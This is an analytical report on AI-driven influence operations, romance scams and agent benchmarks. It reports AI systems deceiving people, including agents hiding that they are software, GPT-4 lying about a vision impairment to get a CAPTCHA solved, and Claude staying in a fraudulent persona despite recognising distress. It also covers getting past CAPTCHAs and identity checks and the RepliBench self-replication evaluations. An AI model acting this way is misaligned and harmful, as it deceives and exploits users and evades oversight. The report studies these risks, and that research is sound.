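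All three results were statistically significant, as expected from the formula. If its weights are zero or positive, as their descriptions imply, a post attacking institutions can lower a reader's trust in them or leave it unchanged, but it can't cause a backlash that raises it. A thousand accounts arguing in one direction should therefore almost always move the average that way. The significance tests show that the simulator produces this effect reliably.

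The matching runs also had no campaign, so comparing against them can't isolate the effect of the agents' autonomy. A thousand scripted bots posting equally often might have done as well. In the peer-voted stress tests, spreading a message over many sources had no reliable advantage once exposure was equal, which suggests why volume matters in such comparisons.

The manager also had information that real operators lack, because its reports included how far users' beliefs had moved. The consultant in the tram example can count likes and read replies, but has no running measure of what residents think. Such a measure makes it much easier for an agent to adapt.

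### Who made the choices

Olejnik writes in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that "AI systems can now operate the whole information campaign". Luca Luceri, one of the USC researchers, told Ballon that simple agents can already coordinate "without human control". Both are right that nobody intervened during a run, but people had made many decisions beforehand, and ordinary code handled others.

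| Experiment | What people set beforehand | What fixed code did | What the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues | Goal, hashtag, team and order to coordinate | Built the feeds and helped determine who acted | Whom to amplify, what to write and the joint plan |
| Buitrago López and colleagues | Topic, audience, aim, workflow and number of accounts | Controlled when and how accounts acted | The narrative to support or oppose, which posts fitted it and the text |
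| Olejnik and colleagues | Beliefs to change, direction and limits | Ran the phases, checked actions and updated beliefs | Narratives, guidance, actions, text and ratings of posts |

IO Factory left the most decisions to the model. Its agents keep their identities, share a goal and respond to feedback, so it comes close to the definition of an AI swarm, but it operates on only one platform. People still set the order of the phases and the actions allowed in each. Buitrago López and colleagues accurately describe their system as "AI-enabled or hybrid" rather than fully autonomous.

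It is less clear how much the USC agents decided for themselves. According to the paper, they selected their actions autonomously, but according to the preprint's appendix, a random number generator governed which actions they took and the model generated the content. The agents' choice of whom to amplify is therefore better evidence of autonomy than how often they posted or re-shared.

### Language models as an audience

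In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models update opinions as people do. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic and asked again. They then had six models play each participant, giving them that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinion, along with the same comments.

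The models changed their opinions more often than the people did, but usually by less. They also gave too many neutral answers. Shrinking every simulated effect by the same amount wouldn't correct for this, because the models get both how many people change their opinions and by how much wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the USC experiment, had the largest average error of the six, at 0.90 points on a five-point scale, and was the only one with a significant overall bias in one direction. The USC experiment measured hashtag use rather than opinions, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but it is a reason to doubt that Llama's simulated users respond to campaigns as voters would.

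The models needed to be given each person's starting opinion. When they had to guess it from traits such as age, education and personality, all six guessed badly, and the later opinions they produced were also wrong. This is a serious problem for the DISARM experiment, where Gemini produced each user's initial belief from an invented persona. Pohl and colleagues did not test Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest average error of the six and still failed at this task.

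The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no correlation with those of the people they were playing, partly because people disagreed with one another, whereas each model tended to favour the same comments whichever person it was playing. This is the more relevant finding for IO Factory, which relies on a model's rating of persuasiveness in every belief update. In a separate comparison, Gemma 4 31B predicted people's final opinions with an average error of 0.69, better than Llama, but it was not among the six models in the ranking test.

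Two of the USC researchers, Jinyi Ye and Emilio Ferrara, later co-wrote *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which found that the format of a prompt can change how simulated agents behave. The researchers gave agents the same persona, written either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list, and had them play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. With GPT-5.2, the change of format alone reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap was about 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about one point with DeepSeek V3.2.

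Other changes mattered much less. In their simulation of a social network with 100 agents, the length of an agent's memory had no significant effect, and doubling the number of recommended posts from five to ten modestly increased interaction between like-minded agents. So changing a simulation's details doesn't always change its results much, but researchers can only tell which details matter by varying them. The USC experiment used one campaign hashtag and, for its main results, one model. Olejnik and colleagues also ran IO Factory with other models, but they describe those runs as preliminary and say the content varied.

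Few researchers seem to run such checks. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on "believability", meaning whether people or other models thought the agents' behaviour looked right. Simulated users can pass that test and still respond to propaganda differently from real people. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that the effect of repeating a claim to simulated users depends on the model, and notes that such users have trouble reproducing toxic behaviour. Accounts in real campaigns face a lot of toxic behaviour, including from people who accuse them of being bots.

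### Free accounts and no moderators

The simulated platforms were also easier to work on than real ones. The USC platform had no moderation or suspensions, and the DISARM experiment left out moderation and recommendation systems. In IO Factory, fixed software rejected actions that broke the experiment's rules, but the reported campaigns faced no moderators trying to find and remove them.

None of the agents had to obtain an account. In the DISARM experiment, "Create Inauthentic Accounts" meant that the software added the accounts to the network. Only about a tenth of the accounts that IntelEye bought for its 2026 experiment were operational. If IO Factory had lost accounts at that rate, it would have had about 100 campaign agents instead of 1,000, and those agents might have had to spend their time replacing the lost accounts. The simulations leave out obtaining and replacing accounts, the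 first and last stages of an operation, where a platform can do most to stop it.

Campaign agents also made up an unusually large share of accounts: a fifth in the USC experiment, about one in eleven in IO Factory and up to 45 percent in the DISARM experiment. No known operation has come near these shares on a whole platform. They are more plausible in a small community, since the tram consultant's 200 accounts would be a tenth of a neighbourhood group with 2,000 members. The simulations are therefore a better model of such a group than of X or Facebook, if its members don't know one another.

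### What carries over to real platforms

The researchers accept many of these limits. Orlando and colleagues say their results compare levels of coordination and don't estimate real-world impact. Olejnik and colleagues say theirs don't estimate real-world persuasion, and they present IO Factory as a place to test defences such as moderation and counter-campaigns. They argue that one can study how agents coordinate, and how to detect or disrupt them, without knowing how many voters the agents would persuade.

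That is a good defence of the experiments, though not of every claim made about them. The audience stands in for people, but the campaign agents are the same kind of software that a real operator would use, so when Llama amplifies its teammates' posts or Gemma revises a campaign's message, the behaviour is real. The finding that current models can keep up a shared campaign over many rounds, with nobody approving each action, therefore still holds. So does the narrower finding that planning meetings add little to how often agents support one another once they have a list of teammates and an order to cooperate. Only one model's results support this second finding, but it means that investigators shouldn't expect every coordinated network to have a command channel.

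The sizes of the belief changes and the ranking of the three DISARM workflows are not reliable evidence about real audiences. The high reach of replies to active discussions is more plausible because it depends less on how a model simulates being persuaded, but it still depends on a simulated feed. Measuring persuasion requires experiments with real audiences.

In the USC experiment, campaign agents were about three times as likely as ordinary users to overlap in what they re-shared, and the overlap was greatest among the agents that planned jointly. The researchers told Ballon that platforms should look at how accounts behave together instead of judging single posts. But real supporters of a candidate also share the same posts, so a platform that used the simulation's figures as a cut-off might remove them. *TeleTwin* (2026) tries to make detection tests more realistic by calibrating a simulation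 to real Telegram discussions of crises, while the researchers still know which simulated accounts belong to the campaign.

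## Adapting messages to real people: the Reddit experiment and studies of scams

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to argue with people on Reddit who didn't know they were talking to software. The accounts posted in r/ChangeMyView, a forum of almost four million users where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that make them reconsider. Unlike simulated audiences, the forum provided human readers and a public sign that a comment had affected one of them.

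According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each of the rest to one of three versions. In the generic version, language models saw only the post. In the personalised version, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had made after reading up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. In the community version, a model the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply. The software drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model chose one by comparing them in a knockout tournament.

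In the Reddit experiment, software generated the argument, the wording and the persona's life story, but a researcher reviewed every comment and could block harmful ones. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments over roughly four months, or about 15 a day, which one person could read in half an hour.

The researchers seem to have rejected few comments during their review. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reported in *META* that the software had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These comments must have passed the review, so a human check on every message does not guarantee much restraint.

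The moderators listed 13 accounts that were still active and said Reddit had already removed others. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a repost of a news report, gives a total of 34 accounts, 21 of which Reddit's filters had hidden. According to the team, however, no forum user ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments.

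### What the comparison with human commenters can show

The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that their authors or others later deleted, which left 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

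The comparison between the three AI versions is a real experiment, because each post was randomly assigned a version. But it provides no good evidence that the inferred personal details helped, because the gap between 18.0 and 16.8 percent amounts to two deltas if the three groups were about equal in size. Training a model on the forum's own successful comments seems to have made it less persuasive.

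The comparison with human users, which produced the headlines, is much weaker. Nobody assigned posts at random to human commenters. People choose which posts to answer and often reply hastily, whereas each AI comment was chosen from 16 candidates. To address this, the team compared its results with those of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in a year. The personalised version ranked around the 99th percentile of these users, and around the 98th among those who also had a long record of earning deltas. The team also checked that the AI accounts had not simply benefited from answering quickly. These checks make it unlikely that careless human commenters explain the whole gap.

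They don't remove the other differences. The team discarded more than half of its posts because the discussions had been deleted, and someone who has just awarded a delta may be less likely to delete the discussion. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, and the human baseline included such posts, the personalised rate would fall from 18 percent to about 8, which is still three times the human rate. The AI accounts could also invent whatever experience suited the argument, such as having worked as a trauma counsellor. Honest commenters can't do this, so part of the AI's advantage may come from lying.

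A better design would have assigned some posts to skilled human writers with similar accounts and the same freedom to invent, and left others without any comment from the team. A poster who gave a delta to the AI might otherwise have given it to a person who made the same point an hour later, so without posts that the team left alone, the experiment can't show how many people changed their minds because of the AI comments. It does show that AI comments often earned deltas from strangers who had asked for counterarguments, and that those strangers believed the personas were real people.

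### The missing consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only in March 2025. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum. Using a copy avoids the consent problem, but the people in it can't respond to a new comment.

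The university's ethics committee had approved a plan for arguments based on values, but the team later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", but its recommendations were not legally binding, according to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch reports that the team did not follow the recommendations.

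The university at first defended the research. It told the moderators, in reply to their complaint, that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university still stood by its approval after the moderators went public in late April. Reddit then banned all the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers dropped the paper before any journal had published it. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that, according to the university, they did so "of their own accord". The university also promised stricter reviews and said that researchers would have to coordinate with online communities beforehand.

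### A week of texting with an agent

Reddit users can award a delta for a single argument, but fraud often requires a stranger's trust over weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could earn that trust. The paper studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text message and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment.

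The experiment reproduced the friendly conversation in the middle of such a scam. Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers, mostly through a university, and used four for a pilot. Another ten dropped out, leaving 22. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed that both partners were people, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They had signed up for a study of how people form relationships online, and the researchers told them the truth afterwards. Staff watched the chats for signs of distress.

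Both partners worked from a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks. The agent had a life story, such as that of a 31-year-old software engineer in Mumbai, and kept summaries of earlier days. People set the plan and the persona, but the agent wrote its own replies and decided whether to restart a conversation that had gone quiet. When one participant asked if it was using AI, the agent said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it.

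At the end, participants filled in three standard questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. The agent's average score was higher, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The agent did best on emotional trust. Its lead was not statistically significant on reliability or on trust in online communication.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46 percent) installed the agent's app and four (18 percent) installed the human's. This gap is weak evidence of a real difference. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. If one of them did not, the figure rises to about 7 percent. Some participants may also have preferred the agent's app itself, since the agent recommended a productivity tool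 and the human a puzzle game.

The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. Real scammers have months of practice, and many face violence if they miss their quotas, so Gressel and colleagues expect them to do better. Each participant talked to both partners, so differences between participants can't explain the result, which makes this a better comparison than the one with Reddit's human users. But the study compared an agent with lightly trained university staff, lasted only a week, and used participants who had promised to keep talking.

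The agent probably did better largely because it was attentive. Participants sent it 70 to 80 percent of all their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". People get tired of asking a stranger about her day, but an agent can keep asking, and each question costs its operator no more than the first.

### Who does the talking in a scam compound

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims forced to do the work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with targets and built their trust. The other 13 percent ran the business and, in the final stage, persuaded victims to invest.

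All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT in their daily work. They pasted in a victim's messages, had the model draft or translate a reply, and sent it themselves. Fewer than 35 percent described early attempts at automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. None knew of an operation that had automated the whole period of trust-building. They said this was because trafficked workers still cost less than the models.

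The insiders also expected people to keep handling the final stage, because one clumsy reply could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues nevertheless predict that full automation is inevitable as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds. The interviews are good evidence of the motive to automate, but it is a guess that managers would trust software to take a victim's savings, and the insiders' answers suggest they would not.

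### A network of fake dating apps

By April 2026, one company had automated most of its conversations with users. Anthropic found that the company, an app studio in China, was using Claude to run personas on more than 20 dating apps while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The users, who were in the United States, paid to keep chatting after using up an allowance of messages.

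That comes to at most 94 messages per user, or about seven a day. Typing them at 20 seconds each would take more than 900 hours a day, the work of nearly 120 full-time employees. A normal-sized staff could not have approved each message.

The studio divided the work according to what each participant could do:

- Claude held the conversations. Its instructions were to move through a fixed series of stages, never to admit to being automated, and to deflect requests for photos or video calls.
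- Real people, whom the studio recruited as gig workers, made live video calls and followed users on social media. They accounted for about a quarter of the profiles that users saw.
- A smaller model from another company suggested three replies whenever a gig worker had a match, and the worker tapped one.
- Ordinary software invented likes and visitors, and kept track of which users had begun to suspect a bot.

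Even the human part of the service was therefore partly automated, since a worker who taps one of three suggestions writes very little. The workers were there mainly to convince users that the profiles were real. A user who had just seen a live face on a video call had less reason to doubt the other profiles, most of which Claude ran.

The personas adapted to what each user wrote, but they followed a sequence set by the studio. They had an easier job than the accounts in an influence operation because the studio owned the apps, so they never had to pass another company's sign-up checks, and because every user had come to meet someone. Anthropic counted the people who talked to a persona, not those who paid, and it reports no total for the money users lost.

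Single exchanges showed almost no sign of the fraud because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in persona. Gressel and colleagues found the same problem with commercial content filters, which they tested on 250 invented conversations for each type of scam. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6 percent of the tax scams but only 2 percent of the romance scams, whose kind messages look harmless individually, and it flagged those few for the wrong reasons.

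Anthropic compares the dating network to a smaller case from 2025, in which someone sold other scammers dating-app messages written by a Telegram bot to use in their own scams. The studio in China instead charged victims directly for the personas' company.

### Persuading someone who agreed to talk

People who join a dating app or post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for a conversation, and participants in most experiments on AI persuasion have in effect done the same. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their agreement with statements about British politics before and after talking to a model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 percentage points (41 percent) further than a fixed message by the same model, which implies shifts of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of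 the conversation's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that such conversations can also have sizable effects on political behaviour, beyond changing survey answers.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, where people used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and gave voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the first group, the assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The second group used an unmodified assistant. The third also used an unmodified assistant, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them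 about basic income.

The table gives the effects both in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ, and as the change in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month. It also includes a separate test, run before the main experiment, in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it.

| Type of persuasion | Standard deviations | Change in support |
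|---|---|---|
| One open argument about basic income | 0.36 | 21 points |
| One assigned chat with a slanted assistant about social media | 0.17 | not applicable |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion about basic income | 0.034 | 1 point |

The main obstacle was finding a chance to mention basic income. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and chose the topic because it relates to jobs and money and so should come up often. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, and the share rose to 60 percent.

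Missed openings explain only part of the difference. If the 40 percent who never saw a mention were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was still only about 0.06, a sixth of the effect of the open argument. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The comparison also favours the open argument because its participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. But if that effect faded at the rate reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 0.14 would be left after a month, four times the effect of the stealth campaign.

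Neither condition reproduces a social media feed. A persona in a feed can raise a subject itself, but the user can scroll past it and may distrust a stranger more than a familiar assistant. A post in a feed is closest to the fixed message in the British experiment, but the researchers measured those 7 points among participants they had asked to read it.

Suppose the tram consultant's city has 100,000 residents and her agents can get 1 percent of them into a long argument about the tram. If each argument worked as well as the open one about basic income, which had an effect of 21 points, the campaign would gain about 210 opponents of the tram line, or 0.2 percent of the city. That could decide a very close vote, but a client who had read only the 21-point figure would probably expect a larger gain.

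### Whether an operation has to change minds

These results give more reason to doubt, as DiResta did in October 2026, that greater output from AI brings greater influence on public opinion. Experiments have shown that models can persuade people who engage with them, but not that covert accounts can get enough people to engage.

One reply is that many operations aren't trying to change opinions. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University made this case to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Linvill and Warren had studied 11 false stories about corruption by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. Each story included a word that had rarely appeared with Zelenskyy's name before. For example, almost nobody had mentioned him and Cartier together until the campaign invented a jewellery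 purchase by his wife. The researchers estimated each story's share of the discussion about Zelenskyy by counting posts on X that contained both his name and the story's distinctive word. In the week after its release, the average story accounted for about 8 percent of all posts about him.

Linvill argues that this can be as powerful as changing beliefs, since politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they think. The 8 percent is good evidence that the stories spread but weaker evidence of influence, because posts that mock or debunk the Cartier story contain the same words as posts that endorse it. Linvill and Warren also picked stories that were already well documented, which may have spread further than most. The study doesn't measure what any politician concluded. Storm-1516 spread the stories through influencers, so the figure also doesn't show what a network of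 agents could achieve.

The argument about apparent consensus is still plausible on a small scale. If a council sees complaints about a planned tram line from 200 fake residents, it may drop the plan even though no real resident has changed their mind. DiResta's doubt about public opinion would not rule this out, but showing that the complaints changed the decision would require evidence from inside the council.

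The harm from harassment and fraud can be assessed without speculating about public opinion. The agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer harmed him by publishing his name alongside invented details. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, nearly all of it presumably from scams run by people rather than agents. Fraud depends on persuasion, but the victim only has to believe that one persona is real. There is better evidence that agents can do this than that they can swing an election, since the 25,000 people on the dating apps were talking to personas that most of them could not check.

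## Tests of whether agents can open accounts, work across websites and refuse harmful tasks

Few of the agents that talked to strangers in 2025 and 2026 are known to have obtained their own accounts. IntelEye bought its agents' accounts, the simulator supplied those in the simulated campaigns, and the dating-app studio owned the apps its personas appeared on. The claim that agents in the Iranian campaign opened accounts themselves rests on unnamed officials. Tests give firmer evidence of what agents can do, because researchers set the task and count the failures.

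### How a web-task test works

A web-task test gives an agent a computer or a set of websites, a goal in ordinary language, and a limited number of steps. The agent receives a picture of the screen, clicks or types, and repeats this with a new picture until it submits its work or runs out of steps or time. A program then checks the outcome. For example, if the goal is to change the delivery address on an order in a copy of an online shop, the program looks up the order in the shop's records, so an agent that reports success without saving the new address fails.

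People complete 72.4 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a widely used test of desktop and web work. Aigazine reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0 percent. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent and Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2 percent in August 2026. Fable 5's result comes from a single run with a limit of 100 steps, but Steel.dev lists an average of 85.0 percent over five runs of the 361 tasks, so little of its score is due to luck.

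Scores have also risen on WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites. According to *AgentBay* (2025), the best agents went from completing 14 percent of the tasks to about 60 percent in two years, while people completed 78 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3 percent on a revised version, WebArena-Verified, and 92.8 percent on Online-Mind2Web, another browsing test.

As agents began to beat people on short tasks, researchers wrote longer ones. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent earns a partial score for the share it passes, and a full pass only if it passes all of them. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports partial scores of 72.6 percent for Astra and 70.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 on the tasks that work without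 an internet connection. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, less than half the human median for the full set.

Full passes are much rarer. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first, with a full-pass rate of 41.7 percent, though OpenAI notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that model's tests.

| Test | Agent | Agent's score | People's score |
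|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 72.4% |
| WebArena-Verified | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 78% on the original WebArena |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, checkpoints passed | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, whole tasks passed | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | – |

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists a partial score of 46.7 percent for GPT-5.5 with a limit of 150 steps. The official default is 500, so some of the gap between that score and Astra's may come from the step limit rather than the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since September, so even the top scores in the table are slightly out of date.

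The gap between partial and full scores on OSWorld 2.0 also shows that agents' failures cluster in some tasks, which go badly wrong after an early mistake, while other tasks go entirely right. If an agent had a 72.6 percent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, it would complete a whole task about once in 5,700 tries. To complete 41.7 percent of tasks, it would have to pass nearly 97 percent of checkpoints. Real agents complete whole tasks far more often than once in 5,700 tries, even allowing for the differences between the two versions of the test.

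A sign-up form is much shorter than any of these tasks, and OpenAI lists filling out online forms among the chores that Astra can take over. An operator is more likely to have trouble with the checks that a website puts in front of the form than with the form itself.

### CAPTCHA puzzles

The most common of these checks is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for software. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) tested agents on 20 modern types of CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3 percent of the puzzles, and every agent did far worse. OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the agents. The most expensive agent cost $94.60 to test and solved 5 percent.

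Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models a year later in *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"). Their benchmark has ten types of puzzle, such as copying distorted text, moving a slider into place and clicking icons in a given order. They first put the puzzles on clean pages, then on pages with distracting or misleading content, and then made the puzzles themselves harder. In a final version, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and movements were consistent with someone actually solving the puzzle.

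| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
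| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Only five of the ten puzzle types had harder versions, and only eight had software that checked how the model reached its answer. On those eight types, Opus 4.6 solved 88 percent of puzzles without that check and 23.8 percent with it, so recognising the answer was evidently easier than reaching it in a way the software accepted. Distorted text, the oldest kind of CAPTCHA, no longer stops the best models. On clean pages, four of the eight models solved every puzzle of this kind.

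The results for single puzzle types are noisy. An extra check can only turn a pass into a failure, so it should not raise a model's score on the same attempts. Yet GPT-5.4's score for restoring an image from tiles rose from 36.5 to 50.25 percent with the check. The two scores must come from different attempts, and the rise of about 14 points must be due to chance or differences between the puzzles. The fall in Opus 4.6's average is far too large to explain that way.

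GPT-5.4 beat the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified, which tests ordinary computer work, but failed about three quarters of the puzzles that included a process check. A high score on ordinary computer work is therefore poor evidence that an agent can register an account on a site designed to block bots.

Newer models would probably do better. Song and colleagues found that middling models often identified the right target but clicked in slightly the wrong place. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, OpenAI reports 92.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra, against 76.9 percent for its predecessor. But HLL reproduces only a puzzle and some checks on behaviour, not a company's whole system for finding bots, so the success rate on a given website could be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

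### Getting a person to help

An agent that can't solve a CAPTCHA can leave it to a person. *AgentBay* reports that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on CAPTCHAs 36 percent of the time. When a person took over the screen, solving the CAPTCHA took 15 to 20 seconds. With these handovers, the success rate rose above 95 percent in all three scenarios tested. The designers also had a person handle every password, which looks more like a security policy than a limit on the model's ability.

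For the tram consultant, this makes CAPTCHAs a minor nuisance. Solving one for each of her 200 accounts, at 20 seconds apiece, would take her 67 minutes, or 24 minutes if the agent solved 64 percent of them. The registration would not be autonomous, but her part in it would hardly affect the outcome. CAPTCHAs limit an operator mainly when there are tens of thousands of accounts, or when the site requires a new CAPTCHA for every post.

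In the best-known test of an AI model facing a CAPTCHA, a human also solved it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described the test, in which the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, to solve the CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment that made it hard to see the images, and the worker supplied the solution. The test was good early evidence that a model would invent an excuse to get a task done, but much weaker evidence that a model could find and hire someone unaided, because GPT-4 could not browse the web by itself and researchers carried out those steps for it.

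### Identity checks and payments

Banks and payment companies require more than solving a puzzle. Their "know your customer" checks require customers to prove who they are, often with a document. An operator may face such a check when opening a payment account to buy software or advertising.

The main public test that includes identity checks is RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025. It measures the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. Doing so would take money and rented computers, so the 20 evaluations include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent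 of the time.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at the later stages of copying themselves onto a new computer and staying there. The stages they handled best also overlap most with running accounts for an operator. An agent working for the tram consultant has to pay for things, but it doesn't need to copy its own parameters.

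The overall figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether models pass identity checks. A model that never passed the identity check but succeeded 66 percent of the time on ten other tasks would still average 60 percent. AISI also warns that the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones and that models are unlikely to self-replicate in real conditions. The warning about self-replication matters less to an operator than the one about simplified tasks, because a self-replicating model must complete every stage in sequence without help, whereas an operator can supply a bank card and a genuine identity document and leave the rest to the agent.

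Software companies have made it easier for agents to pay by building tools for it. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed interfaces that connect AI models to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. The survey relied on publishers' descriptions of their tools, so it indicates what tools are available, not how often agents make payments or how often those payments succeed.

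### Why a low success rate can be enough

If opening an account and publishing a first post takes twelve independent steps, an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete all twelve 54 percent of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). At 99 percent per step, it will succeed 89 percent of the time. A small improvement in each step therefore produces a large improvement on the whole task, which is one reason scores on long tasks can rise so quickly from one model to the next.

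One hard step can undo this. If the sign-up page adds a CAPTCHA that the agent passes 23.8 percent of the time, as Opus 4.6 did when scoring counted the process, the overall success rate falls from 54 percent to 13 percent. Raising the success rate on each of the other twelve steps to 99 percent would bring the overall rate only to 21 percent, so the operator would gain more from the consultant's 20 seconds of help.

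Whether a success rate of 13 or 30 percent is good enough depends on what the operator wants. An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries, since the chance of five straight failures is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. To open 200 accounts, it would need about 667 tries. The consultant doesn't care which tries succeed, because one invented resident is as useful as another, and software can make most of the failed attempts without her attention.

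A single important task leaves no such room for failure. If the agent has to transfer a client's money to the right supplier, a success rate of two in three is far too low, and the money may be gone before the agent can try again. Former scam workers expected people to keep handling the final stage of a fraud for much the same reason. Mass registration is therefore among the first tasks for which an unreliable agent is useful.

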